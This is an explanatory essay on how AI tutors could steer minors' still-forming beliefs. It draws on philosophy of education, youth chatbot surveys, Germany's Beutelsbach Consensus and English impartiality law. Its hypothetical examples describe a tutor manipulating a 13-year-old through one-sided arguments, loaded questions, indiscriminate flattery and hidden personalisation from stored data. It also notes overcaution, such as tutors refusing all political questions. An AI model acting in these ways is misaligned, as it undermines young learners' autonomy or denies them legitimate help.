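# How AI tutors should handle learners whose beliefs are still forming without steering them

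## What it means to steer a learner

An AI tutor is a conversational AI system that people use for learning, such as a school's homework product or a general chatbot like ChatGPT that a pupil opens at home. Minors (people under 18) ask these systems about fractions and essay structure, but also about politics, religion, right and wrong, and themselves, often before they have settled what they think. A tutor can help them work through such questions, but it can also move them toward an answer in ways they do not notice or could not defend. Philosophers of education have argued for decades about when a human teacher's help becomes steering, and the same question applies to AI tutors.

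Suppose a 13-year-old has to write a paragraph about food for school. She asks her homework tutor whether eating meat is wrong, and adds that she thinks it is probably fine. Here are four replies that could change what she believes.

The tutor could argue one side by explaining that farmed animals can suffer, that cattle produce methane and that many people live well without meat. All of this is accurate, but it leaves out everything thoughtful meat-eaters say in response.

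An AI tutor could ask a learner a loaded question, such as how she feels about an animal dying for a meal she doesn't need. She cannot answer without accepting that she doesn't need the meal.

The tutor could tell her that her view is mature and well considered, and offer to help her write it up. It would have given her the same compliment if she had said that eating meat is probably wrong.

Or the tutor could use what the company has stored about her. She has often mentioned her horse, so the tutor opens by comparing a cow with a horse. She never learns why she got that comparison and her classmate did not.

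### How a tutor produces a reply

Four layers go into each of these replies. The first is the model, a very large set of numbers that an AI laboratory adjusts until the model predicts text well. The laboratory then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers, all before the pupil types anything. The second layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or school gives the model before a conversation starts, such as to be friendly, to write for ages 11 to 14 and to give hints before answers. Many products add a third layer, a learner model, which is a stored record or estimate of what the pupil knows, prefers and has said. The last layer is the conversation so far, including her new question.

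When the learner presses "send", the software joins the system prompt, the relevant parts of her record and the conversation into one text. The model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and the software picks one and adds it to the end. This repeats until the reply is complete.

| Layer | Who controls it | How it could tilt the answer about meat |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The laboratory | Training text or ratings that favour one side, or that reward flattery |
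| System prompt | Usually the education company; sometimes the school adds to it | An instruction to promote sustainable diets, or to keep pupils happy |
| Learner model | The education company, within settings the school may choose | A choice of arguments to suit what she has said before |
| Conversation so far | The pupil, together with the tutor's earlier replies | Her own "probably fine", which the model may echo |

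The school also chooses the product and, where its rules restrict AI, decides whether pupils may use it. At home, a pupil may use an AI lab's own chatbot with no school or education company involved. The pupil then depends on one company for the model, the standing instructions and the stored memory.

None of the people involved wrote the reply about meat. A one-sided answer could come from an instruction in the system prompt or from an imbalance in the training that no one noticed, and the pupil would read the same words either way. This is a problem for any definition of steering that depends on what the teacher intended.

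### How many minors use AI for study and advice

Most 13-year-olds in the United States have now used an AI chatbot. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) presents a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. In the survey, 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used AI chatbots. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

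Schoolwork is one of the main things American teenagers use chatbots for. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on an autumn 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. In the survey, 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, and one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots' help, while 12% had used them for emotional support or advice.

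The JED Foundation, a mental health group, has since published a much higher figure than Pew's for personal use. Nearly two-thirds of the 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 it surveyed used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The two results don't show a trend, because JED's category is broader than Pew's, and Pew recruited its teenagers through their parents while JED surveyed pupils in schools.

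A Gallup study from November 2026 covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% of them had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Many of the respondents were adults, so these percentages don't describe minors specifically. None of these surveys' headline figures counts questions about morals, politics or religion, and "advice" could mean help with choosing shoes. Still, many young people clearly use these systems for more than homework, and often use the same chatbot for both.

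### Persuasion and manipulation

Teaching gives a learner knowledge or a skill, ideally with a way to check it. Rational persuasion has the narrower aim of offering someone reasons for a conclusion and leaving them to weigh those reasons. A tutor that explains the argument from animal suffering and points out which steps people dispute is teaching. If it also recommends the conclusion based on those reasons, it is persuading as well.

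Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion and coercion, but disagree about what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most theories into three rough groups.

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this describes subliminal advertising or hypnosis as popularly imagined. None of the four replies fits, because the pupil reads each one and thinks about it. A looser version counts any non-rational influence, which includes the praise and the loaded question but also much ordinary moral teaching. Teaching the Golden Rule, for example, involves asking people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they do. A tutor that asked the pupil to imagine a hen's life in a cage would be doing something similar, and it would be odd to always call that manipulation.

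Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a version of this idea that suits software better. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The comparison with the horse is the clearest case, since the pupil sees the argument but not the record behind it. The one-sided argument partly qualifies, because a 13-year-old who has never met the other side can read what the tutor wrote but cannot easily notice what is missing. The difficulty for this view is that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, such as the loaded question, are visible, yet most people call them manipulative.

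Other theories treat manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, attention and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. A person falls short by believing something false, focusing on something less relevant, or feeling an emotion that does not suit the situation. So the one-sided argument could be manipulative without containing a false sentence, because it directs her attention to half of what matters. The loaded question is harder to judge because it makes her feel guilty, and whether guilt suits the situation depends on whether eating meat is wrong, which is what she asked. People who disagree about the answer to an open moral question may therefore also disagree about whether the tutor tricked her.

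Another problem with the trickery account is that some of its defenders say the manipulator must regard the belief or emotion as faulty, and it is unclear whether an AI tutor regards anything as faulty. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes trickery as the most influential account of manipulation but rejects it.

The remaining account explains manipulation as pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug mainly because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient could refuse, but refusing is awkward. A pupil may feel something similar if the tutor is warm when she agrees and cool when she doesn't, especially if she thinks the tutor is judging her. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) warns that learners may begin to treat AI tutors as legitimate authorities, confidants or evaluators. The praise in the example is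 a weaker case because it would have followed either opinion. It does not push her toward one answer, though it may make her first thought harder to give up. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

Several philosophers, beginning with Joel Rudinow in 1978, have settled for an "either/or" definition of manipulation. This is also sensible for AI tutors, so from here on manipulation means influence that works by deceiving, pressuring or bypassing a person's judgement. The drawback is that this definition leaves open what the different forms have in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill responds that applied ethics can often do without a single definition, and that it matters more to identify the feature of an influence that worries people and ask whether it is a problem. Someone reviewing a tutor's transcripts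 can identify and assess such features.

This definition also leaves out intention, and philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires it. Some would say that software without intentions cannot manipulate anyone. Others say that it manipulates in a looser sense, or exerts "manipulation-like" influence. Michael Klenk's proposal, which fits AI tutors best, is that a manipulator influences people while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to them. On a related view, an algorithm can be manipulative because its designers did not take enough care to prevent it. If a company tuned its tutor to keep pupils chatting and never checked how the tutor did so, the tutor could be manipulative on that view even if the company had no opinion about meat.

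### Indoctrination

Manipulation can happen in a single message, while indoctrination usually refers to a course of teaching and its lasting effects. *The Problem of the Criteria of Indoctrination* describes indoctrination as putting beliefs into a student's mind while bypassing her free and critical deliberation, and then discusses how anyone could recognise it. In 1972, the philosopher Ivan Snook sorted the proposed criteria into four types: method, content, intention and outcome.

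Under a method test, whether teaching counts as indoctrination depends on how it is done. The Blog of the APA's *the limits of indoctrination talk* (2026) mentions one version, in which the teacher instils beliefs "with no regard for argument or evidence". The loaded question fails this test, but the one-sided argument might pass because it consists of argument and evidence. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, raises the same difficulty with religious teaching, where students may learn the arguments for God's existence and rebuttals to the usual challenges, and many people would still say they had been indoctrinated. A tutor that gave the pupil ten replies to meat-eaters would likewise be no better than one that gave her none.

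Content tests judge indoctrination by what the teacher teaches, most often by whether it is an ideology, meaning a worldview with fixed beliefs about how things are or ought to be. If strict vegetarianism is an ideology, then teaching it as correct is indoctrination. But democracy is also an ideology in this sense, so ordinary civics lessons that promote it would count too. Limiting the charge to bad ideologies does not help much, because reasonable people disagree about which ones are bad. The test is also of little use for judging the praise, which contains no doctrine of its own.

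Snook himself held that a teacher indoctrinates by intending pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. On the meat question, if an education company told the model to win pupils over to one diet whatever they say, the company has that intention. If the slant came from training data, there may be nobody who intended it, and so no indoctrination by Snook's test. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, argued that intention is not a necessary feature, and that the debate had neglected the learner's experience. AI tutors make his point more pressing, because they can leave a pupil unable to take the other side seriously without anyone having planned it, and the pupil is just as badly off as if someone had.

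Outcome tests start from that pupil. In the version Ranalli discusses, teaching is indoctrination when it produces dogmatism, the habit of ignoring or dismissing relevant challenges to what one believes. A single reply about meat is unlikely to do that, but a year of replies might. The objection is that some dogmatism looks harmless. A child who believes the Earth is round and dismisses flat-earth theories without studying them does not seem to have been harmed.

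The outcome view is nonetheless the most useful one for a tutor whose intentions are unclear or absent. Indoctrination here therefore means teaching that leaves a person holding a belief while closed to evidence and argument about it. The child in the last example has not necessarily been indoctrinated, provided she would listen if someone showed her real evidence. The practical drawback is that nobody can determine the outcome from a single transcript, so anyone assessing it has to go back to the learner later.

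### Why these definitions fit minors badly

Most accounts of manipulation assume a competent adult. Robert Goodin, for example, tests whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the person's presumed will. But the 13-year-old asked about meat because she was unsure, so she has no settled will for the tutor to go against. In medical ethics, manipulation matters largely because it undermines consent, but children do not consent to their education. Adults choose the school, the syllabus and usually the tutor, years before the child could assess those choices.

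Teachers cannot wait until a child is able to consent to the beliefs they teach. Ranalli describes a "paradox of indoctrination": education aims to produce people who hold their beliefs rationally, but pupils must first accept principles of reasoning that they cannot, or should not, yet evaluate. A young child learns that reasons matter before she can ask why they do. If teaching a belief before a pupil could consent to it always counted as indoctrination, all schooling would be indoctrination, and the word would not distinguish one kind of teaching from another.

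Every tutor shapes beliefs somehow, but that does not justify shaping them on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the debate over "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice. The fact that Jones cannot help bumping into people on a crowded train does not mean he may deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, a tutor has to put some consideration about eating meat first, but that does not entitle its makers to choose the order that wins the most converts.

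A tutor can also make the opposite mistake. Jun Zhao, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues in *Designing for children’s autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence* that policies against AI manipulation assume some capacity for self-government, whether still forming or mature. Designers who assume that children have very little of this capacity overprotect them and hold back their development, as a tutor would if it refused to discuss meat with her at all. Designers who assume that children have all of it overlook how vulnerable they are, as a tutor would if it debated her the way it would a graduate student.

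Adults can reasonably protect a learner's intellectual autonomy while it is still growing. Intellectual autonomy is the ability and habit of forming and revising one's beliefs on reasons one has weighed oneself. It comes in degrees, and teaching can strengthen or weaken it. So before considering consent, we can judge influence by whether the teaching leaves her better or worse able to examine the belief later.

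### The two halves of steering

Steering means shifting a learner's belief by means other than reasons the learner can examine, or pushing one answer to an open question. Under this working definition, proposed for AI tutors, a reply can steer a learner even if nobody intended it to.

The first half is about means and applies to every subject. It covers manipulation and milder things such as careless praise. A tutor should not convince a pupil that the Earth is round by making her feel stupid, even though the belief is true.

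The second half applies only to open questions, where informed and reasonable people still disagree. A tutor can steer a learner on these questions even with good reasons. A tutor might, for example, state only facts and answer every objection, but return to the same verdict on meat whenever the subject comes up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a person who keeps offering rational arguments after the listener has made clear they are unwelcome. That seems to be too much influence, but not manipulation. An adult may find it merely tiresome, but a 13-year-old who is still forming her view, and who may see the tutor as an authority, is less able to dismiss it.

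By this definition, the one-sided argument steers the learner because it pushes her toward an answer and leaves out reasons on the other side that she would need. The loaded question steers her in both of these ways too. The praise can make her more confident without giving her any reason related to meat, though it doesn't push her toward a particular answer.

The comparison with the horse is the hard one to judge. Good teachers fit their examples to their pupils all the time, and whether a cow differs from a horse in any way that matters is a fair question that she can examine. The software is teaching if it picks the horse because she will understand the argument better, but steering if it picks the horse because she is more likely to give in. She cannot tell from the reply which it is doing.

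## Which questions a tutor should settle and which it should leave open

The 13-year-old with the homework about food might also ask her tutor whether cattle contribute to global warming. The well-supported answer is yes, because cattle give off methane, which warms the atmosphere. If the tutor gave her "both sides", it would mislead her about the evidence. If it then told her in the same tone that eating meat is wrong, it would steer her on an open question. A tutor that is equally cautious or equally frank about everything will make one of these mistakes, so someone has to decide beforehand which questions are settled and which are open.

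Philosophers of education usually discuss this as a choice between directive teaching, which aims to bring the learner to a particular answer, and non-directive teaching, which does not. The philosopher Michael Hand defines the difference by whether the teacher intends to persuade. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, finds this unsatisfying because two teachers could then do the same thing and only one be at fault. He looks at behaviour instead, such as asserting a claim or marking it correct. This works better for software, which may have no intentions. A tutor that marks "God exists" as a wrong answer in a quiz is teaching directively, whatever its makers intended. Tillson also describes "micro-directivity", meaning small signals such as a nod at one pupil's opinion and a raised eyebrow at another's. An AI tutor does something similar if it answers one opinion with "Exactly!"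 and another with a request for evidence.

### The behavioural criterion

In 1971, Charles Bailey proposed the simplest test, that teachers should treat a question as controversial if a number of people disagree about it. Later writers call this the behavioural criterion. A developer could apply it using opinion polls, without judging whose reasons are good.

The usual objection to Bailey's test is that it treats too many questions as open, since some people believe the Earth is flat and some deny the Holocaust. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, mentions a 2014 assignment that asked eighth-graders in California to examine whether the Holocaust happened or was propaganda for political and financial gain. The test would permit this assignment simply because Holocaust deniers exist. The philosopher Robert Dearden pointed out that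 children also argue about capital cities and spellings, which they could look up. Anders and Shudak (2016), in *Criteria for Controversy*, report that Dearden also worried this approach encourages the idea that truth is just whatever some group believes.

The American education researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy respond with a narrower test. In *Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, their "politically authentic" criterion treats a political issue as open when it has traction in public decision-making, for example on ballots, in courts or in party platforms. This excludes the question of whether the Earth is flat, and it prepares pupils for the debates they will face as voters, even when some positions in those debates are irrational.

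The drawback is that politicians then help decide what pupils learn to see as open. A party could reopen almost any question by putting it in its platform. Which questions count as open also changes with politics. According to *The paradox of partisanship*, American teachers who might once have treated same-sex marriage as open now find that others expect them to teach it as settled, and the choice itself can look partisan. But Hess does not apply the test to plain matters of fact. In an interview in Michigan Public's *Politics In The Classroom* (2015), she says that whether climate change is occurring is settled, while what to do about it is open.

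### The epistemic criterion

Dearden proposed in 1981 that teachers should treat a question as controversial when people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". This is the epistemic criterion ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). By reason he meant the public knowledge, critical standards and ways of checking claims that people have developed so far. A question can therefore move from open to settled, as some questions about the far side of the moon did. An AI tutor's training ends on a particular date, so unless the tutor can look things up, it may keep teaching a question as open after researchers have answered it.

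In 2008, Hand gave the best-known defence of the criterion. He argued that education should mainly aim to make pupils able and inclined to think rationally, so teachers should encourage them to accept a claim only if the evidence is good enough. If a teacher stays neutral wherever people disagree, pupils may conclude that a belief needs agreement rather than evidence to support it.

Hand applies the same test to morality. Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a study guide to an earlier article by Hand, explains that Hand examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong and found none rationally defensible. He concluded that schools should teach directively that such acts are morally acceptable. A tutor that followed Hand would tell a pupil this even if the pupil's family and friends all disagreed. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) accepts his view that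 a teacher can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrinating anyone, but argues that the risk of indoctrination remains in many realistic classrooms.

The epistemic criterion is hard to apply because people also disagree about what reason allows. Bertucio, who is sympathetic to the criterion, borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's argument that each side in modern moral debates reasons consistently from its own premises, with no shared standard for comparing them. On this view, declaring a moral question closed only expresses the preferences of whoever declares it. Bertucio argues that, in practice, what counts as controversial would depend on the opinions of most teachers, or on the loudest opinions, and the epistemic criterion would turn into the behavioural one.

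Dearden himself admitted that serious people can disagree about whether a question is controversial at all, and wondered whether voting or calling in experts could resolve it. He took some comfort in the fact that people who disagree about a question often at least agree that it is controversial. Hand is more optimistic and says that conscientious reasoners have reached agreement on important questions in most areas of life. Bertucio's counterexamples include abortion, euthanasia and torture. Hand (2026) surveys later objections in *Revisited* and still defends the criterion.

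Agreement among experts can partly determine which questions a tutor should settle. Anders and Shudak would call an issue controversial if the authoritative experts in the relevant fields cannot agree. A book reviewed in Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy* similarly separates disputes among experts from disputes that divide only the public, and puts evolution and global warming in the second group. Tillson explains that deferring to experts can be rational because nobody can master every specialism, and teachers inherit most of what they know from people who did the research. Agreement can also justify confidence. If several people do a long sum separately and get the same answer, each has reason to be more confident in it.

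This gives a tutor a usable test for biology or climate science, where it is fairly clear who the experts are. It is much less useful in ethics. Moral philosophers disagree about a great deal, and even when they agree, many people would deny that a philosopher's training gives anyone authority over right and wrong. But some moral questions, such as whether slavery was acceptable, have only one answer with a serious defence. A tutor can treat these as settled without claiming that most moral questions are like them.

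Warnick and Smith objected in 2014 to Hand's argument that neutrality teaches pupils to disregard evidence. They argued that a maths teacher who sets a problem without giving the answer does not suggest that there is no answer. Tillson accepts this and bases his own, narrower defence of the criterion on what he calls momentous propositions, about which being wrong or uninformed does real damage. He imagines a world in which only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. If a heavy smoker gets lung cancer and asks why nobody told him, his doctor has plainly done something wrong, even if the smoker never asked about the risk.

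The maths example is important for AI tutors, many of which give hints before answers. Holding back an answer so that a pupil can work it out is different from presenting the question as open. A tutor can hold back an answer about photosynthesis for as long as the pupil is making progress. But if she says that vaccines cause autism, Tillson's argument implies that the tutor should correct her before the conversation ends.

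Warnick and Smith prefer "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher says which position seems most reasonable, gives the reasons, and asks pupils to consider why it might be wrong. Tillson worries that using this tone for everything would give pupils the same confidence in how the dinosaurs died as in the fact that they existed. His example shows that "settled" and "open" are the ends of a scale. On many scientific questions, a tutor should say that most experts favour one answer and roughly how sure they are.

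### The political criterion

The political criterion is based on the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and liberties. Hand formulates it this way: a moral question is controversial when those values do not imply an answer. A school could teach that racial discrimination is wrong, because political equality rules it out, but not that one religion is better than another. McAvoy (2023), in *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, describes a related argument by the political theorist Amy Gutmann. Gutmann holds that a democracy may use its schools to preserve itself, and so may teach toleration and mutual respect even when these are politically disputed, provided it does not restrict rational debate about how to live. John Petrovic has defended a version of the criterion that rests on liberal principles such as equality.

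Hand's main objection is that the line between public and private values limits what a state may force people to do, whereas directive teaching gives information and advice. Diet is a private matter in which the government should not force anyone to eat vegetables, but it is still good for schools to encourage healthy eating. Public values can also be mistaken or change. Anders and Shudak give the example of divorce, which people once condemned as a threat to the family and now mostly accept. Under the political criterion, teachers would have had to teach first that divorce was wrong, then that the question was open, and then that divorce was acceptable.

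Defenders can answer that a lesson is never merely advice when the law requires children to attend. McAvoy similarly argues that a society should not compel children to go to school and then use the school to win them over to one political party. "Public reason" liberals would therefore limit what schools teach to what all politically reasonable citizens could accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that this position either has absurd consequences or undermines itself in trying to avoid them. Their position also brings back the problem Bertucio raised, because what schools may teach would depend on who counts as reasonable.

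### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies the three criteria to four questions that a pupil might put to a tutor.

| Question | Behavioural | Epistemic | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did humans evolve from earlier species? | Open, because many people reject it | Settled: yes | No verdict, because public values do not answer questions of biology |
| Have human activities caused most of the recent warming? | Open, because many people doubt it | Settled: yes | No verdict, for the same reason |
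| How high should a carbon tax be? | Open | Open, because it depends on uncertain forecasts and on how much weight future people deserve | Open, because no basic right implies a particular rate |
| Does God exist? | Open | Open, according to Hand and Tillson, though some believers and some atheists consider it settled | Open, because a liberal state does not take sides |

The criteria give different answers mainly on questions of fact. Under the behavioural criterion, a biology tutor would present evolution as one opinion among several. The political criterion was designed for moral questions and has to be combined with another test for factual ones. Its defenders could add that public institutions should rely on uncontroversial science, but they would then be using something close to the epistemic criterion.

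All three leave the carbon tax open, but parts of that topic are settled, such as the fact that burning coal releases carbon dioxide. Similarly, in religion, Tillson contrasts the claim that Christianity is true with the claim that the Christian Bible contains four gospels, which a teacher can simply assert. So a tutor should sort individual claims rather than whole topics. In the homework about food, it can state as fact that cattle produce methane and still leave open whether the pupil should eat beef.

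The criteria conflict more sharply over moral questions about private life. Whether same-sex relationships are wrong is an open question in most countries by the behavioural criterion, but a settled one by Hand's. Supporters of the political criterion disagree about what public values imply.

The epistemic criterion is the best starting point for a tutor, because the other two can require the tutor to misstate evidence or leave it with no answer. But the criterion is only as reliable as the people applying it, so on moral questions they should have to show that the opposing arguments fail, not just that they find the opposing view offensive.

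### The Beutelsbach Consensus

German teachers have worked with a written answer to this problem for 50 years. In 1976, when left-wing and conservative educators were fighting over what civics lessons were for, the civic education agency of Baden-Württemberg held a conference in the town of Beutelsbach. Hans-Georg Wehling, who took the minutes, wrote up three principles on which the participants seemed to agree, though they did not sign anything, and he put a question mark in his title. *The Beutelsbach Consensus* (Reinhardt, 2016) gives the principles in English.

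One principle is that teachers may not overwhelm pupils by catching them off guard, by any means, to give them "desirable" opinions and so stop them from forming an independent judgement. Another is that whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must also appear controversial in the classroom. The third is that pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways to influence that situation. Critics later thought this too selfish, and a revised version adds other people's perspectives and a shared responsibility for society.

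The principles cover the two halves of steering quite well, since the ban on overwhelming pupils concerns the means of influence and the controversy principle concerns pressing one answer to an open question. But the phrase "scholarship and politics" combines two tests, whether the evidence leaves a question open and whether people argue about it politically. The phrase works for a carbon tax, which economists and parties both argue about. The cause of recent warming is controversial in some countries' politics but not in climate science, and the principle does not make clear what a teacher should do then.

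Many German teachers take the Beutelsbach consensus to mean that they must be neutral. Schröder (2025) calls this a misunderstanding in *Klimadidaktik und Beutelsbacher Konsens*, a guide to teaching about the climate, and cites Wehling's 1977 text, which describes the teacher as neither neutral nor overwhelming. Schröder also gives two reasons for limiting the time a class spends on climate denial. People tend to find a false claim more believable if they have met it before, even after a fact-check, and presenting a rejected view as equal to a well-supported one distorts pupils' picture of the evidence.

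He then imagines two teachers, only the first of whom violates the consensus. The first allows no criticism of Germany's shift to renewable energy, tells the class to attend a climate strike, and gives the lowest mark to anyone who stays away or arrives by moped. The second lets pupils voice any opinion and debate climate policies, and rewards good participation on either side. The second teacher also spends a double lesson on recognising climate denial, but does not put the findings of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, up for debate.

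That seems right, but Schröder's list of things teachers can rely on goes beyond science to include the temperature limit in the Paris Agreement and a 2021 ruling on climate policy by Germany's Constitutional Court. A tutor can report what governments promised and what the court decided. But if it treated the temperature limit as beyond dispute, it would be using climate science to settle a policy question. Scientists can estimate the damage at two degrees of warming, but that estimate doesn't settle how much a country should pay to prevent it. A developer could easily cause this mistake by telling a tutor to "follow the science."

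Siegfried Schiele, whom Schröder quotes, would draw the boundary elsewhere. He wanted a wide range of views allowed in classrooms because he believed that open argument does not usually lead to extremism, but he would not give equal standing to positions that contradict the core of the constitution. Wehling had asked whether teachers should accept a prejudice as a controversial opinion, and how they could tell the difference, but the conference did not settle this.

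Reinhardt, a former civics teacher, adds that the teacher's task depends on the class. If pupils already disagree, the teacher only needs to moderate. If they all agree, she has to introduce other views herself, and if they are bored, she may provoke them with an opinion, though she should explain the tactic later. An AI tutor usually talks with one learner at a time, with no classmates to object, so it has to introduce other views itself, like the teacher whose pupils all agree. Provocation suits it less well because the learner may close the app before the tutor explains the tactic.

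### Political impartiality in English schools

England relies on law rather than professional consensus. Section 406 of the Education Act 1996 requires local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers of state-maintained schools to forbid the promotion of partisan political views in the teaching of any subject. When political issues come to pupils' attention at school or in activities the school organises, section 407 requires the same bodies to take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views. Separate regulations place similar duties on academies and private schools.

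The Act does not define "balanced", but a court did in 2007. The government had sent secondary schools copies of Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and Stewart Dimmock, a parent and school governor, went to court to stop it. In *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education and Skills*, Mr Justice Burton took "partisan" to mean one-sided and "balanced" to mean fair and dispassionate. He said balance did not require equal treatment of opposing views. A teacher could, for example, strongly prefer the theory that the moon is not made of green cheese. He found the film broadly accurate on the science but identified nine errors or exaggerations. Schools could show it if teachers had guidance notes that put these points in context.

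Government guidance from 2022 makes much the same distinction as Hess. Under it, teaching the science of climate change is not teaching a political issue, and schools need not include unfounded denials for the sake of balance. What to do about climate change may be a political issue, and then the duties apply. New Zealand Initiative's *Teaching children to participate in the contest of ideas* quotes Nadhim Zahawi, then education secretary, as saying that teachers must not present "contested theories and opinions" as facts. Mary Bousted, a leader of the largest teaching union, objected that the guidance would make teachers reluctant to discuss controversial topics at all. An education company worried about complaints could likewise have its tutor refuse every political question.

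These duties fall on schools and the authorities that run them, not on software companies. A school that used a slanted tutor in lessons would have to address the slant, but the Act does not cover a pupil using the same tutor at home.

### When teachers share their own views

When a tutor leaves a question open, the pupil may ask for the tutor's opinion. Hess and McAvoy studied how human teachers handle this in a project that ran from 2005 to 2009 and involved 1,001 high school students. The 35 teachers they surveyed split evenly over whether sharing their views was appropriate. Opponents feared that students would adopt the teacher's view, or pretend to for a better grade. Supporters thought that sharing their views could show students how to reason through a hard issue, and some felt it was more respectful to reveal a bias than to hide it.

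Students were more relaxed about teachers sharing their opinions. McAvoy reports that 79% of the 518 students who answered one survey thought it was fine for social studies teachers to do so. About 77% did not expect to adopt their teacher's view, but 41% suspected that other students would change their minds. The 23% who thought they might be swayed tended to be poorer and to know less about politics, so an average can hide the students most at risk.

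Hess and McAvoy found no sign that classes moved toward their teachers' ideology over a course, although in politically uniform schools teachers and students mostly agreed from the start. The approval figures are weaker evidence than they look because students mostly supported whatever their own teacher did. In a follow-up, 297 agreed with their teacher's policy on sharing views and 12 disagreed. Students whose teachers kept their views private said they had to think more and felt more responsible for taking part.

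Sharing a view means presenting it as one among many, while advocating it means trying to persuade. Students accepted sharing but disliked teachers who "push" or "preach". McAvoy is more troubled by what she and Hess call "political seepage", such as when an economics teacher remarks in passing that every indicator has improved under President Obama and that anyone who disagrees is ignorant. Some students will hear bias, while others will take the remark as fact. Other researchers found that teachers who let such remarks slip usually don't remember them. An AI tutor could make similar remarks in a worked example or a reading passage, where a pupil doesn't expect an opinion.

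A study of 369 middle-school pupils in coastal North Carolina found that they generally shared their teacher's belief about whether global warming was happening, but reached their own conclusions about the cause (NC State, 2016). Teachers and pupils there also share a community and its news, so their agreement does not prove that the teachers influenced the pupils.

There are good reasons to hold an AI tutor to a stricter rule than these teachers. McAvoy discusses a teacher who wears a Hillary Clinton campaign button to school in 2016. Pupils see the button as one adult's opinion if other teachers wear different ones, but if every teacher wears the same button, the school seems to be taking a side. One AI tutor serving every class in a school, or in thousands of schools, is much closer to a school where every teacher wears the same button.

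McAvoy also describes a teacher whose class has studied gun laws for two weeks, and doubts that the teacher's opinion could easily sway students who have weighed so much evidence. But a pupil may ask an AI tutor for its opinion in the first minute. The argument that teachers can model how to reach a view also gives a tutor little reason to share its own, because the tutor can show how different people weigh the same considerations without choosing between them. The tutor should therefore decline to pick a side on open questions and should say plainly why. It should not claim to be free of bias, since its training may have given it a slant that nobody has noticed.

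### The right to an open future and parents' claims

Besides teachers and states, parents have a claim, and so does the adult that the child will become. In a 1980 essay, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". Some adult rights, such as choosing a religion or a career, mean little to a small child, but other people can violate them in advance. Feinberg gave the example of an infant's right to walk down the street. The infant cannot walk yet, but someone who cut off her legs would already have violated that right. He called such rights "rights-in-trust", which adults must protect until the child can use them.

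Feinberg's main example was *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade, about two years before state law permitted. The parents feared that high school would draw their children away from the faith. Feinberg thought the court gave too little attention to the children, who might grow up to want a life that needed more schooling. In his view, education should ideally leave the adult able to choose among as many kinds of life as possible.

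Claudia Mills, among others, has replied that nobody can keep every future open. A child who spends her afternoons on the violin can't spend them on gymnastics, and a child who samples every religion for a month misses what it is like to grow up in one. A more modest version of Feinberg's right would avoid this objection by protecting a child's ability to examine and leave the beliefs she grew up with, while allowing parents to give her some beliefs to start from. This is close to protecting her intellectual autonomy.

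Parents and religious communities can defend their influence on children's beliefs on grounds other than having come first. Sharing a way of life is part of what makes family relationships valuable, and a minority faith may not survive if the surrounding culture educates the community's children. The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to respect parents' right to have their children educated in line with the parents' religious and philosophical convictions. In *Kjeldsen* (1976), however, the European Court of Human Rights upheld compulsory sex education in Denmark, saying that schools could teach such subjects if they did so in an objective, critical and pluralistic way and did not indoctrinate.

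Some parents object even to that, because treating the family's faith as one option among many already changes how a child holds it. American courts have moved toward these parents. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that a school could require children to use a reading series that exposed them to beliefs their parents rejected. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court sided with parents in Maryland who wanted to withdraw young children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The majority thought the books presented particular moral views as ones the children should accept.

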